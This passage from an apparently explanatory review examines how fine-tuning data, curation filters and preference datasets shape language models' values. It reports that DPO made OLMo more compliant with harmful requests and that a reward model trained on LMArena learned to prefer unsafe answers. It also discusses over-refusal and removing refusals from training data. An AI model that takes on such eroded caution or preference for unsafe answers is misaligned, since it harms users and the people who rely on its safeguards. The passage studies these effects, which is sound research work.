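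|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Progressive economic policy | −0.38 | +0.66 | −0.28 | +0.03 | +0.14 | −0.17 |
| Death penalty | −0.17 | +0.48 | −0.31 | −0.07 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Immigration | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Climate action | −0.03 | +0.25 | −0.21 | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

WildChat made the model more neutral on every topic, and the other three base models changed in the same direction. Alpaca's effect was smaller and less consistent. It raised support for immigration by 0.15 in Llama 3 3B but by only 0.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

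The model also changed early when trained on WildChat. Its drift time was 0.09 for all five topics in the table, so it had finished changing within the first tenth of training. The drift times for SFT are all multiples of about 0.09, which suggests that 0.09 was the first checkpoint and that the change may have come sooner.

### The imprint of the model that wrote the answers

To see where these stances came from, Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples that resembled their test questions and had GPT-4o classify their stances too. Of the matching examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The models had largely learned the stances in their training data.

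In a sample of 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, GPT-3.5 declined to give a view in 62% and weighed both sides in the other 38%. If the sample is typical, about 45% of WildChat's examples on these topics are refusals of some kind (62% of the 72.3% that are neutral). OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to answer like this, and a developer who fine-tunes on WildChat copies that decision, probably without having considered it.

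DaVinci003's answers in Alpaca often take sides. One test question was whether abortion should be legal and free under any circumstances. The Alpaca-trained version of Llama 3 3B began its answer "Yes, I believe that abortion should be completely legal". The WildChat-trained version answered that as an AI language model it had no personal opinions, then summarised the debate.

However, WildChat and Alpaca differ in their prompts as well as in the model that wrote the answers. WildChat's prompts come from real users, some of whom wanted an argument about politics, while Alpaca's are mostly short tasks generated by a model. A cleaner experiment would have two models answer the same prompts and compare the results of training on each set of answers.

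Alpaca's "support" is also hard to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues connect it to a known tendency of synthetic datasets to be agreeable, but supporting most of these topics is also the progressive position. Supporting the death penalty usually isn't, and training on Alpaca lowered support for it in all four models. That fits a progressive lean better than general agreeableness, although the changes were small and support for religion rose in three of the four models.

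The results for race suggest a problem with the measure. GPT-4o was given only the word "racism" as the topic to judge, and by its scores, training on Alpaca raised Llama 3 3B's support for racism by 0.13. GPT-4o may have counted some answers that supported *anti*-racism as support for racism. A 92% agreement rate over 100 answers doesn't rule out such a mistake on one topic out of eleven.

### Why ordinary preference data changed less

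After SFT, the team trained the models further on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs from each, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. The models' stances mostly stayed as they were after SFT. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT generally establishes a model's values and that preference optimisation rarely changes them.

They attribute this to the data. For each pair, they measured the value gap as the distance between the stance probabilities of the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

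$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \big(P(s \mid y_w) - P(s \mid y_l)\big)^2}$$

The sum runs over support, neutral and oppose. If one response certainly supports a topic and the other certainly opposes it, the gap is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If one response has probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other has 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the gap is about 0.14. Most pairs in both datasets had very small gaps, and the responses in these pairs differed mainly in length, tone or style.

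When the two answers in a pair take nearly the same stance, training makes one more likely and the other less likely, so most of the effect on the model's stance cancels out.

However, this distance has no direction, so it doesn't show whether small gaps add up over 61,000 pairs or large ones cancel out. The team's own figures show some sign of a consistent push. With UltraFeedback, the neutral stance declined for all three algorithms on abortion, immigration and climate change, by between 0.05 and 0.24. The largest decline, for SimPO on climate change, is about as big as the 0.25 that WildChat had added in Llama 3 3B. That is too large for the paper's description of "minimal to no" drift.

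### Pairs written to disagree

To find out whether the algorithms *could* change a model's stances, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answer each one twice, once as a strong supporter of the topic and once as a strong opponent. In one version of the dataset, the supportive response was always labeled as preferred, and in the other, the labels were swapped.

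The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the WildChat-trained Llama 3 3B.

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| | oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| | oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
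| | oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |

DPO had by far the largest effect. The paper's main text labels the last DPO figure, 0.46, as a change in support, but the appendix shows that opposition to immigration rose by 0.46, while neutral fell by 0.40 and support by 0.06. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO amplifies stances a model already leans towards and moves it only part of the way towards others. This fits the results for Qwen 3 4B quite well, since DPO added 0.56 to support for immigration but only 0.16 to opposition. It fits the table less well, because opposition on abortion rose by 0.90, close to a complete reversal, and DPO added more to opposition than to support on three of the four topics.

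**PPO** barely changed the model. The paper's explanation is the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, and a smaller penalty did allow larger changes. There may be another reason. A model that almost always declines to take sides writes few opinionated answers for PPO to reward, whereas DPO's dataset supplies them ready-made. In line with this, PPO did shift a model that had trained on the more opinionated Alpaca data, adding 0.37 to opposition to immigration and 0.54 to opposition to progressive economic policy. (The appendix prints the same figures for a Qwen and a Llama model, so one of the two entries is probably a mistake.)

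**SimPO** came in between. It works like DPO without the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the responses in tokens, so the loss compares average log-probability per token. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response should score higher. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO stops changing the model once the preferred response leads by this margin, though they found that changing $\gamma$ had little effect.

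The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, could also explain much of the contrast. The team took its settings from earlier work and trained DPO with a learning rate of 0.00001, 20 times the 0.0000005 used for the other two algorithms. It varied $\beta$ and $\gamma$ but reports no test with equal learning rates. So the experiment clearly shows that preference data with a large value gap can overturn the stances a model learned in SFT, but it is weaker evidence about which algorithm does this most.

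### OLMo 3 at each stage

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) found a bigger role for preference optimisation in a model that people actually use. It follows OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model whose developers published its data and a checkpoint from every stage. After pretraining, OLMo went through SFT on reasoning ("Think" SFT), SFT on ordinary assistant answers ("Instruct" SFT), DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

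The researchers ranked 265 values at each of these points, using 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other without naming them. For each request, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample responses, seven per value, ranging from strongly opposed to the value (0) to strongly in favour of it (6). A model judge compared OLMo's response with these samples and placed it on both scales. The value with the higher position won, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the values from the wins and losses.

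Such rankings summarise some models better than others. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026), which introduced the method, the rankings predicted the winner of new comparisons 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

OLMo's ranking of values changed most in Instruct SFT and DPO. Think SFT changed it less, and reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed it least, possibly because its rewards only checked for correct answers. Instruct SFT, which included data written to teach safety, moved cautious values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" up the ranking. DPO then moved them back down and raised others, such as "luxury", "goal orientation" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". The final model did not put much weight on safety. The interpretability company Goodfire separately found that this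 kind of curated DPO data also made models comply with more harmful requests.

### Refusal as a common factor

Scores on these 265 values don't change independently, because for some values the sample response that favours the value most strongly is a refusal. If a request involves copying someone's work, for example, a model scores 6 for "intellectual property rights" by declining. A model that becomes more willing to help with everything will score lower on all such values at once, whatever it has learned about copyright or trauma.

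The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its top-rated sample responses that are refusals, and compared these scores with where the values ranked in 12 leading models. Values with high refusal scores tended to rank high in the Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of a model's seemingly detailed value profile reflected how often it refuses.

A second test used only requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse, and included no refusals among the sample responses. The same values still tended to rise and fall together, though less strongly. So refusal doesn't fully explain the pattern, and a broader kind of caution seems to affect how a model answers even when it doesn't refuse.

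### Forecasting the change from the data

If the data determines how a model's values change, it should be possible to forecast the change without training the model. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an earlier short paper from the same project, tried this for OLMo's DPO stage. They ran both responses in each preference pair through the model as it was before DPO and subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. They compared the difference with an activation direction for each value $v$:

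$$\text{forecast}_v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)\cdot u_v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state for a prompt and response, $u_v$ is the direction for value $v$, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The product is large when preferred responses express the value more than rejected ones do. A positive forecast does not guarantee that the value will rise, because a direction can include generic features that almost any dataset would match. The researchers therefore used only the order of the forecasts across values.

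That order matched the real changes with a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from OLMo refusing less, and they think the forecast probably captured only that drop in refusals. Someone who guessed that DPO would make OLMo refuse less could have predicted much of the new ranking from the refusal scores alone.

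The longer study tested the method on many more models and datasets, along with two alternatives, one based on gradients and one that used a separate text-embedding model instead of OLMo's activations. Most forecasts were better than chance. Activations worked best for DPO, and text embeddings worked surprisingly well for SFT. Training on a dataset of buggy code lowered some safety-related values, even though the prompts looked harmless. Text embeddings failed on this dataset, but activations gave a moderately good forecast.

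A forecast from 1% of a dataset was nearly the same as one from all of it, so the values seem to have been spread thinly through the data rather than concentrated in a few striking examples. Selecting examples that lean toward a value could also strengthen the effect. OLMo became more cautious when trained on only the more cautious half of WildChat than when trained on all of it.

The method wrongly forecast that training on the "harmless" portion of HH-RLHF would make OLMo safer, because the preferred responses in that data are safer than the rejected ones. Training made OLMo less safe because even the preferred responses were much less safe than what OLMo would have written by itself. A developer who only compares the preferred responses with the rejected ones would miss this.

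The researchers call their forecasting results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations were too simple. Their method ranks the changes but can't predict their size, which is often what a developer most needs to know.

### How far the two studies conflict

SFT changed the models' values a great deal in both studies. Preference optimisation changed them little in one study and a lot in the other, but this apparent disagreement comes partly from what each study measured.

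Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions on 11 mostly political topics, while the OLMo researchers measured priorities across all kinds of requests, including many that a cautious model would refuse. DPO could make a model more willing to help with a risky request without changing its answers about immigration.

A ranking can also exaggerate a small change. If dozens of values have nearly equal scores, a slight increase in the model's willingness to comply can reorder many of them. A large change in a ranking might therefore reflect about as much change in the model's answers as a drift of 0.10 in a stance.

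The results are fairly consistent where the measures overlap. Most of WildChat's neutral answers were refusals, which a stance score counts as neutral. Training on UltraFeedback reduced neutrality in all nine reported cases, and part of that drop may have come from fewer refusals. DPO also reduced refusals in OLMo.

The preference data differed as well. According to the RLHF Book's *From Research to Practice* slides, OLMo 3's developers deliberately added weak models to the pool that wrote the responses, and picked the worst response. This would make the two responses in a pair differ more than in a typical dataset, though not necessarily in their values. Neither study compared the value gaps in OLMo's data and UltraFeedback with the same tool.

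Training on OLMo's preference data undid some of the caution that the model had learned from its SFT data, so developers cannot safely assume that SFT sets a model's values and preference optimisation preserves them. That pattern does hold for political stances with two particular datasets. Asking OLMo's published checkpoints the 550 questions would show whether its political stances moved too.

The OLMo study does support one of Bhatia and colleagues' claims about DPO. The researchers trained OLMo on a sample of its own preference pairs, then repeated the training with the labels swapped. The original labels made the model less cautious, and the swapped labels made it more cautious by a larger amount. OLMo was already fairly cautious after SFT, so the same pairs had more effect when they reinforced what it had learned than when they opposed it.

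### When helpfulness training erodes an earlier value

In both studies, the base models' values came from pretraining and weren't chosen for the experiment. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, instead gave a model a particular value and tested whether it survived further fine-tuning. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples from Dolly and another on 5,000 coding examples from Magicoder, using the same settings.

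The models answered 30 English questions in which an animal's welfare is at stake, though the user may not mention it. In one, a farmer asks how to manage a herd of wild horses that is damaging the land. The Dolly-trained model recommended culling and fencing, with a budget per head, and scored 0%. The coding-trained model also listed culling, but it discussed the ethical problems, suggested fertility control and rehoming, and scored 100%.

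The researchers ran a separate comparison with GRPO, using 1,500 prompts and a different helpfulness dataset. These are the average scores:

| Further training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Before this training, the model scored 60.2%. So SFT on helpfulness data removed much of what the model had learned, while SFT on code made no statistically significant difference. The gap also appeared in other languages, where the code-trained model scored 48.6% and the Dolly-trained one 22.9%, even though all the SFT data was in English.

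Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data changes the parts of the model's internal representations that hold moral judgements, while coding data mostly changes other parts, but they didn't measure those representations. They conclude more broadly that helpfulness data may erode any value it leaves out. If they are right, curators affect a model's values through the subjects they exclude as well as those they include.

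Another possible explanation is that Dolly made the model worse in general. On the test's control questions, the Dolly-trained model scored 22%, against 56% before training and 78% for the coding-trained model. Dolly has known quality problems, including typos and factual errors. The GRPO results make it less likely that Dolly alone is responsible, but the two copies in that experiment also had different reward models. Both ended up far below the starting score, so coding data did not protect the value there.

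A second test, of moral reasoning on subjects other than animals, was inconclusive. In one run on 67 English questions, the coding-trained model beat the Dolly-trained one by 25.5 percentage points. In another run, which also included the questions in Malay and Hindi, its lead in English was only 2.8 points and not statistically significant. The paper emphasises the larger figure and does not explain the difference.

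The experiment covers one model, one value and one judge. It also has no third kind of training data, such as maths, so it's unclear whether coding data does unusually little harm to earlier values or helpfulness data does unusually much. Repeating the experiment with a better helpfulness dataset and a third kind of data would show how much of the loss is specific to compassion.

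## What do selection criteria encode without saying so?

Seawell and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can lose a value simply because its fine-tuning data leaves that value out. Curators usually decide what to leave out by applying rules about length, tone, accuracy or safety, rather than by working from a list of values. These rules can also change which opinions and writers remain in the data.

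Researchers have measured some of these effects by running a filter on a large set of texts and counting what it removes. For other rules, one can only infer the effect from the wording. Most of the counts come from pretraining filters, which sort web pages rather than prompts and responses, so applying these counts to fine-tuning requires further inference.

### LIMA's rules

Zhou and colleagues described their selection rules in detail. For the Stack Exchange examples, they divided the site's communities into 75 on science, technology and maths and 99 on everything else, and took 200 examples from each group. They chose high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer only if it met these conditions:

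- Its score from users' votes was at least 10.
- It had between 1,200 and 4,096 characters.
- It did not use the first person ("I", "my").
- It did not refer to other answers.

Each rule involves a judgement about what makes an answer good, even though it also has a sensible purpose. The score reflects the tastes of the people who vote in that community. The minimum length, roughly 200 words, excludes one-sentence answers, even to questions that deserve no more. The ban on the first person keeps the assistant from learning to make up a past with openings like "When I was a student", but it also excludes answers that give personal experience as a reason for doing something.

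Suppose people on three Stack Exchange communities ask whether an ageing parent should move in with their adult children, and these invented answers come top:

| How the answer begins | Score | Characters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "List the care the parent needs, then compare what it would cost at home and elsewhere." | 35 | 2,100 | Kept |
| "I took my mother in six years ago. It cost me a promotion, and I would do it again." | 90 | 2,600 | Dropped (first person) |
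| "Yes. They looked after you when you couldn't look after yourself." | 22 | 400 | Dropped (too short) |

The rules concern only form and popularity, but they removed both answers that appealed to duty and left only the one that treats care as a matter of costs. Other invented answers would give other results, since a first-person answer could just as easily express regret about the move. The example shows how a rule about form can change which positions remain. It is not evidence that this happened in LIMA, where the measured benefit of filtering was a higher helpfulness grade.

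The other sources involved choices too. wikiHow articles explain how to reach a goal and usually take the goal for granted. Zhou and colleagues noticed that witty or sarcastic replies on Reddit often get more votes than informative ones, so they picked Reddit examples by hand. They trusted votes on Stack Exchange but not on Reddit because the top-voted answers on Stack Exchange sounded more like a helpful assistant.

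The team based its own prompts on the interests of its members and their friends. A group of nurses or farmers would probably have asked about other things. The team also wrote its answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question first, because early experiments suggested that a consistent format improved the model. An angry or openly partisan answer would not have fitted that tone, even on a subject that makes many people angry.

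### Asking a model to grade the data

For AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT a grading prompt with a blank for the property to rate, which they filled with "accuracy" but did not define. That works for a question about the capital of France. But if the question is whether a town should ban cars, ChatGPT might give an answer a low score because it is one-sided or because it differs from what ChatGPT would have written, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

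Chen and colleagues measured one unintended side effect of their filter. It kept only 12% of Alpaca's coding examples (85 of 718), compared with 18% of all examples, and they link this loss to the resulting model's weaker coding. Counting moral and political questions the same way would show whether the filter also removed them disproportionately.

DEITA trained its graders on a different idea of quality. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each response several times to make it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed, and then rank the versions. The rewriting instructions therefore did much to define what counted as good.

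In the published examples, the wordier versions scored higher. A request for a birthday wish for an animal lover scored 1 for complexity, while a version that replaced "animals" with phrases such as "species of fauna" and asked for personal reminiscences scored 6. A one-sentence answer naming a book about a political movement scored 2 for quality. A long paragraph praising the same book scored 5, though it said almost nothing more about the movement. When ChatGPT rated the book answers separately for accuracy, it gave them all 4.5, enough to pass the AlpaGasus filter. These examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often wordier versions score higher.

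DEITA then multiplies the two scores:

$$s = q \times c$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response and $c$ is the complexity of the prompt. An excellent answer to a simple question might score $5 \times 1 = 5$, while a mediocre answer to a harder one scores $3 \times 3 = 9$. The scores for each exchange in a conversation are added together, so long conversations have an advantage. People who ask short, plain questions are therefore likely to have less influence on the dataset, though this is an inference from the formula, not a count of whose conversations were selected.

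### Reward models as graders

A curator can also use a reward model to choose responses, as PiKa's developers did. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models and similar systems, and examined five highly ranked ones closely. In one test, each model scored two continuations of a short context, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. The leading models tended to score the anti-stereotypical continuation higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and occupation. These preferences partly cancelled out, so a model could look almost neutral overall.

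Choosing a reward model with a better benchmark score would not reliably prevent stereotyping. Across 24 models, scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, correlated at 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and 0.52 with avoiding religious ones. The correlation for gender was −0.37, which could be due to chance with so few models.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. In a test of everyday moral judgement, the model with the highest benchmark score preferred the acceptable action in only 39% of pairs with a generic question as the prompt, but in 99.6% with explicit instructions. A curator who sees the first result might conclude that the model has bad moral judgement, when the main problem is the prompt.

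Some of a reward model's preferences come from the base model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, ranked possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual goals, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model's top answers were versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model's were versions of "Love".

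Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. The difference is relative, however, since even the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 individual-goal words among their ten highest-scoring answers. One-word answers are also very different from the paragraphs in a fine-tuning dataset, so it is unclear how much the choice of base model would change which paragraphs a curator keeps.

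Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting the models with whose preferences to follow was not enough on its own to correct this.

### Length and diversity

Selecting the 1,000 longest responses excludes two-sentence refusals and blunt answers such as "No, that would be cruel," although length looks like a more neutral criterion because no model has to judge anything. Zhao and colleagues argue that long responses contain more useful information and are harder for a model to memorise. But a model trained on them is given only long answers to moral questions, including questions that most people would settle in a few words.

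Diversity rules are meant to prevent a few subjects from dominating. LIMA's developers used a sampling temperature, $\tau$, of 3 to spread their examples across Stack Exchange communities. In the usual form of this method, the chance of drawing from community $i$, which has $n_i$ questions, is:

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A community with 1,000 times as many questions as another supplies only 10 times as many examples, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. This gives small communities more weight than their size alone would give them, which is a judgement about what a model should learn.

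Balancing the subjects in a dataset does not ensure that it represents opinions evenly. An answer supporting a car ban and one opposing it share a prompt and much of their vocabulary, so DEITA's check for similar examples may flag them as near-duplicates. If so, DEITA keeps only the higher-scoring answer. Comparing the stances of the skipped and selected examples would show how often this happens.

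### Whose writing quality filters remove

The developers of GPT-3 trained a filter to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then used it to select pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

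Each of these effects was modest. Doubling local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in a school's average score, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. LIMA's rules favour similar writing, although its developers wrote them by hand for a different purpose.

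The filter did not measure truthfulness. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The quality filters often selected for subject matter. One was trained on pages popular on Reddit. Keeping only the tenth of pages it scored highest retained 43% of those by game developers, while dropping the tenth it scored lowest removed 31% of those by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average.

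Filters meant to check only whether a page is in English also had uneven effects. One removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with other languages.

Not every result favoured the powerful. Lucy and colleagues found that the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, though they had expected organisations' polished writing to fare better. They also found no significant link between a country's GDP and its pages' scores.

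### Toxicity and safety filters

A blocklist removes any text that contains a listed word, whatever the writer meant by it. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, compared two versions of C4, a large collection of web pages, one with a blocklist and one without. They looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. The blocklist reduced the number of pages that a classifier labelled as this variety by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, but reduced the whole collection by only about 8%, from 395 million pages to 365 million.

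Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove web pages in African American Language than pages in the variety of English associated with white Americans.

These numbers depend on a weak classifier. Three speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the texts it had identified as their variety and found recognisable features of it in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the apparent bias against African American Language may therefore be bias against song lyrics and spam.

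The blocklist also partly worked, since annotators judged more of the text inappropriate or stereotyping in the version without it. But they barely agreed about which texts were inappropriate, and not at all about which reinforced stereotypes. A developer who lets one person or model decide adopts a view that other speakers of the same variety may reject.

Developers often filter fine-tuning datasets. A rule that deletes every prompt containing a slur would also delete a question from someone quoting a slur they had just been called, and the model would have fewer examples of how to answer such questions.

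### Removing refusals

Safety filters remove harmful content, but some developers have removed the refusals instead. In 2023, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, in *The Poison of Alignment*, prepared a dataset from conversations in their chat app and an existing public dataset. They deleted refusals because they considered them uninformative, which removed about a third of the data. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with and without the refusals:

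| Test | Before fine-tuning | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 45.9% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 32.0% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.6% | 22.6% | 28.1% |

Bekbayev and colleagues compare refusals in fine-tuning data to poison and report gains of 4% to 33% from removing them. The 33% gain is on HumanEval, where the model solved 20 of 164 problems instead of 15. Even with the refusals removed, the model did worse on HumanEval and DROP than it had before fine-tuning. They also didn't test whether deleting a random third of the data would have had the same effect.

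These tests contain only questions that a model should answer, so refusing could never raise a score. Bekbayev and colleagues reasonably complained that many refusals in their data were responses to harmless prompts. But they deleted the justified refusals along with the mistaken ones and report no safety tests.

Deleting refusals can also change the political balance of a dataset, even if nobody selects for opinions. Refusals probably make up about 45% of WildChat's examples on the political topics that Bhatia and colleagues studied. Without them, the share of answers that take a side would rise from 28% to about 50%.

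### Is random selection more neutral?

A curator could reply that some criterion is unavoidable, and Gururangan and colleagues accept this. Nobody can collect a uniform sample of everything people write, and they argue that no collection of text suits every purpose.

Sampling at random from an existing pool does not solve the problem, because the sample keeps whatever slant the pool has. A large random sample of Alpaca would lean towards support on political topics about as much as the full dataset does. Turning off a filter also can't restore writing that the pool never contained. According to the classifier, only 0.11% of the pages in C4 were in African American Language even before the blocklist removed any, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do.

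Random selection is useful because, on average, it adds no slant beyond what is already in the data pool. Before training, a curator can estimate how much slant another selection rule adds by scoring the stances of the examples it keeps and comparing them with those in a random sample of the same size.

A difference between the two would not necessarily justify abandoning the rule. LIMA's developers had good reason to avoid an assistant that invents personal details such as a mother or a lost promotion. But they could have rewritten first-person answers instead of dropping them, keeping the argument about duty and removing only the "I".

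## Whose preferences do preference datasets record?

Every pair of responses in a preference dataset carries a label, which directly shows only that somebody, following a developer's instructions, picked one response from a small set the developer supplied. Developers generally treat these labels as a record of what people want, but other people might have picked differently, and so might the same person with other instructions or other responses.

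### Finding out what a dataset can teach

Movva and colleagues developed a method for describing a preference dataset before anyone trains on it. A dataset's measurable preferences are the ways the two responses in each pair differ, and its expressed preferences are the differences that predict which response annotators chose. Annotators' labels can express a preference only if the paired responses differ in that respect.

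Movva and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each response in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of it and negative if the second does. They use GPT-5 to name each feature from five pairs in which it is strong, and a smaller model to check the name against 300 other pairs.

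Only the last step uses the labels. For each feature $j$, a regression estimates the probability that annotators preferred response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $a$, $b_j$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. Without $\ell$, the estimated effect of a feature such as "gives examples" would include the effect of making answers longer, which annotators often like anyway.

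The researchers then convert $b_j$ into a change in win rate. This is a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus its predicted chance when it has less, with both responses the same length. A change of −31 points means that the response with more of the feature wins roughly 34.5% of the time and its rival wins 65.5%.

### What annotators rewarded and punished

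Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some results for four of them. LMArena collects votes from visitors to a public website, who write their own prompts and compare two chatbots' answers. The other three datasets use recruited annotators.

| Dataset | What one response does more than the other | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
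|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| | Avoids sexual content | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
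| | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| | Promotes traditional, cautious choices | +17 | 20% |

LMArena's voters punished refusals, while HH-RLHF's labels favour responses that don't go along with violent or illegal requests. The two groups were doing different tasks, so this contrast doesn't by itself show that HH-RLHF's annotators cared more about safety. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the harmlessness data. Workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the *more harmful* of two responses, and the dataset records the other response as preferred. These workers were identifying harm, not choosing the answer they would rather receive. Someone who asks LMArena's chatbots for a sexual story and gets one refusal has an obvious reason to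 vote for the other answer.

Community Alignment's annotators seem to have rejected sustainability advice because it was irrelevant, rather than out of hostility to environmentalism. Three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the advice was often beside the point. For example, one user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and the rejected answer recommended renting or thrift shopping to protect the environment. But a reward model trained on these choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

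Developers often combine several preference datasets, and the preferences in them can conflict. Jokes raise a response's win rate on LMArena and Reddit but lower it in HH-RLHF. A model trained on the mixture might learn a compromise that suits neither group of raters, or follow the preferences in whichever dataset is larger.

### How well the features explain the labels

The researchers measured how well the features predict labels in pairs not used for fitting, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672, while a reward model fine-tuned on each dataset averaged 0.766. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this varied from 93% for LMArena to 30% for HH-RLHF. The list of features therefore omits much of what HH-RLHF's annotators responded to.

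Some of Community Alignment's annotators explained why they chose a response, but the method never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, according to a model judge, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted preferences and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful for learning what people prefer.

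These checks support the names and the correlations. They don't show that a feature caused anyone's choice, as the sustainability example illustrates.

### Reversing a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to change what a model learns. They trained a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 3B, on LMArena's data and tested it on the safety section of RewardBench 2. It scored 8.9%, while random guessing scores 25%, which means it had learned to prefer unsafe answers.

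The researchers then found the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and trained again. The safety score rose by 37 percentage points to 46.2%, which the paper describes as a gain of 37%. Performance in other areas, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

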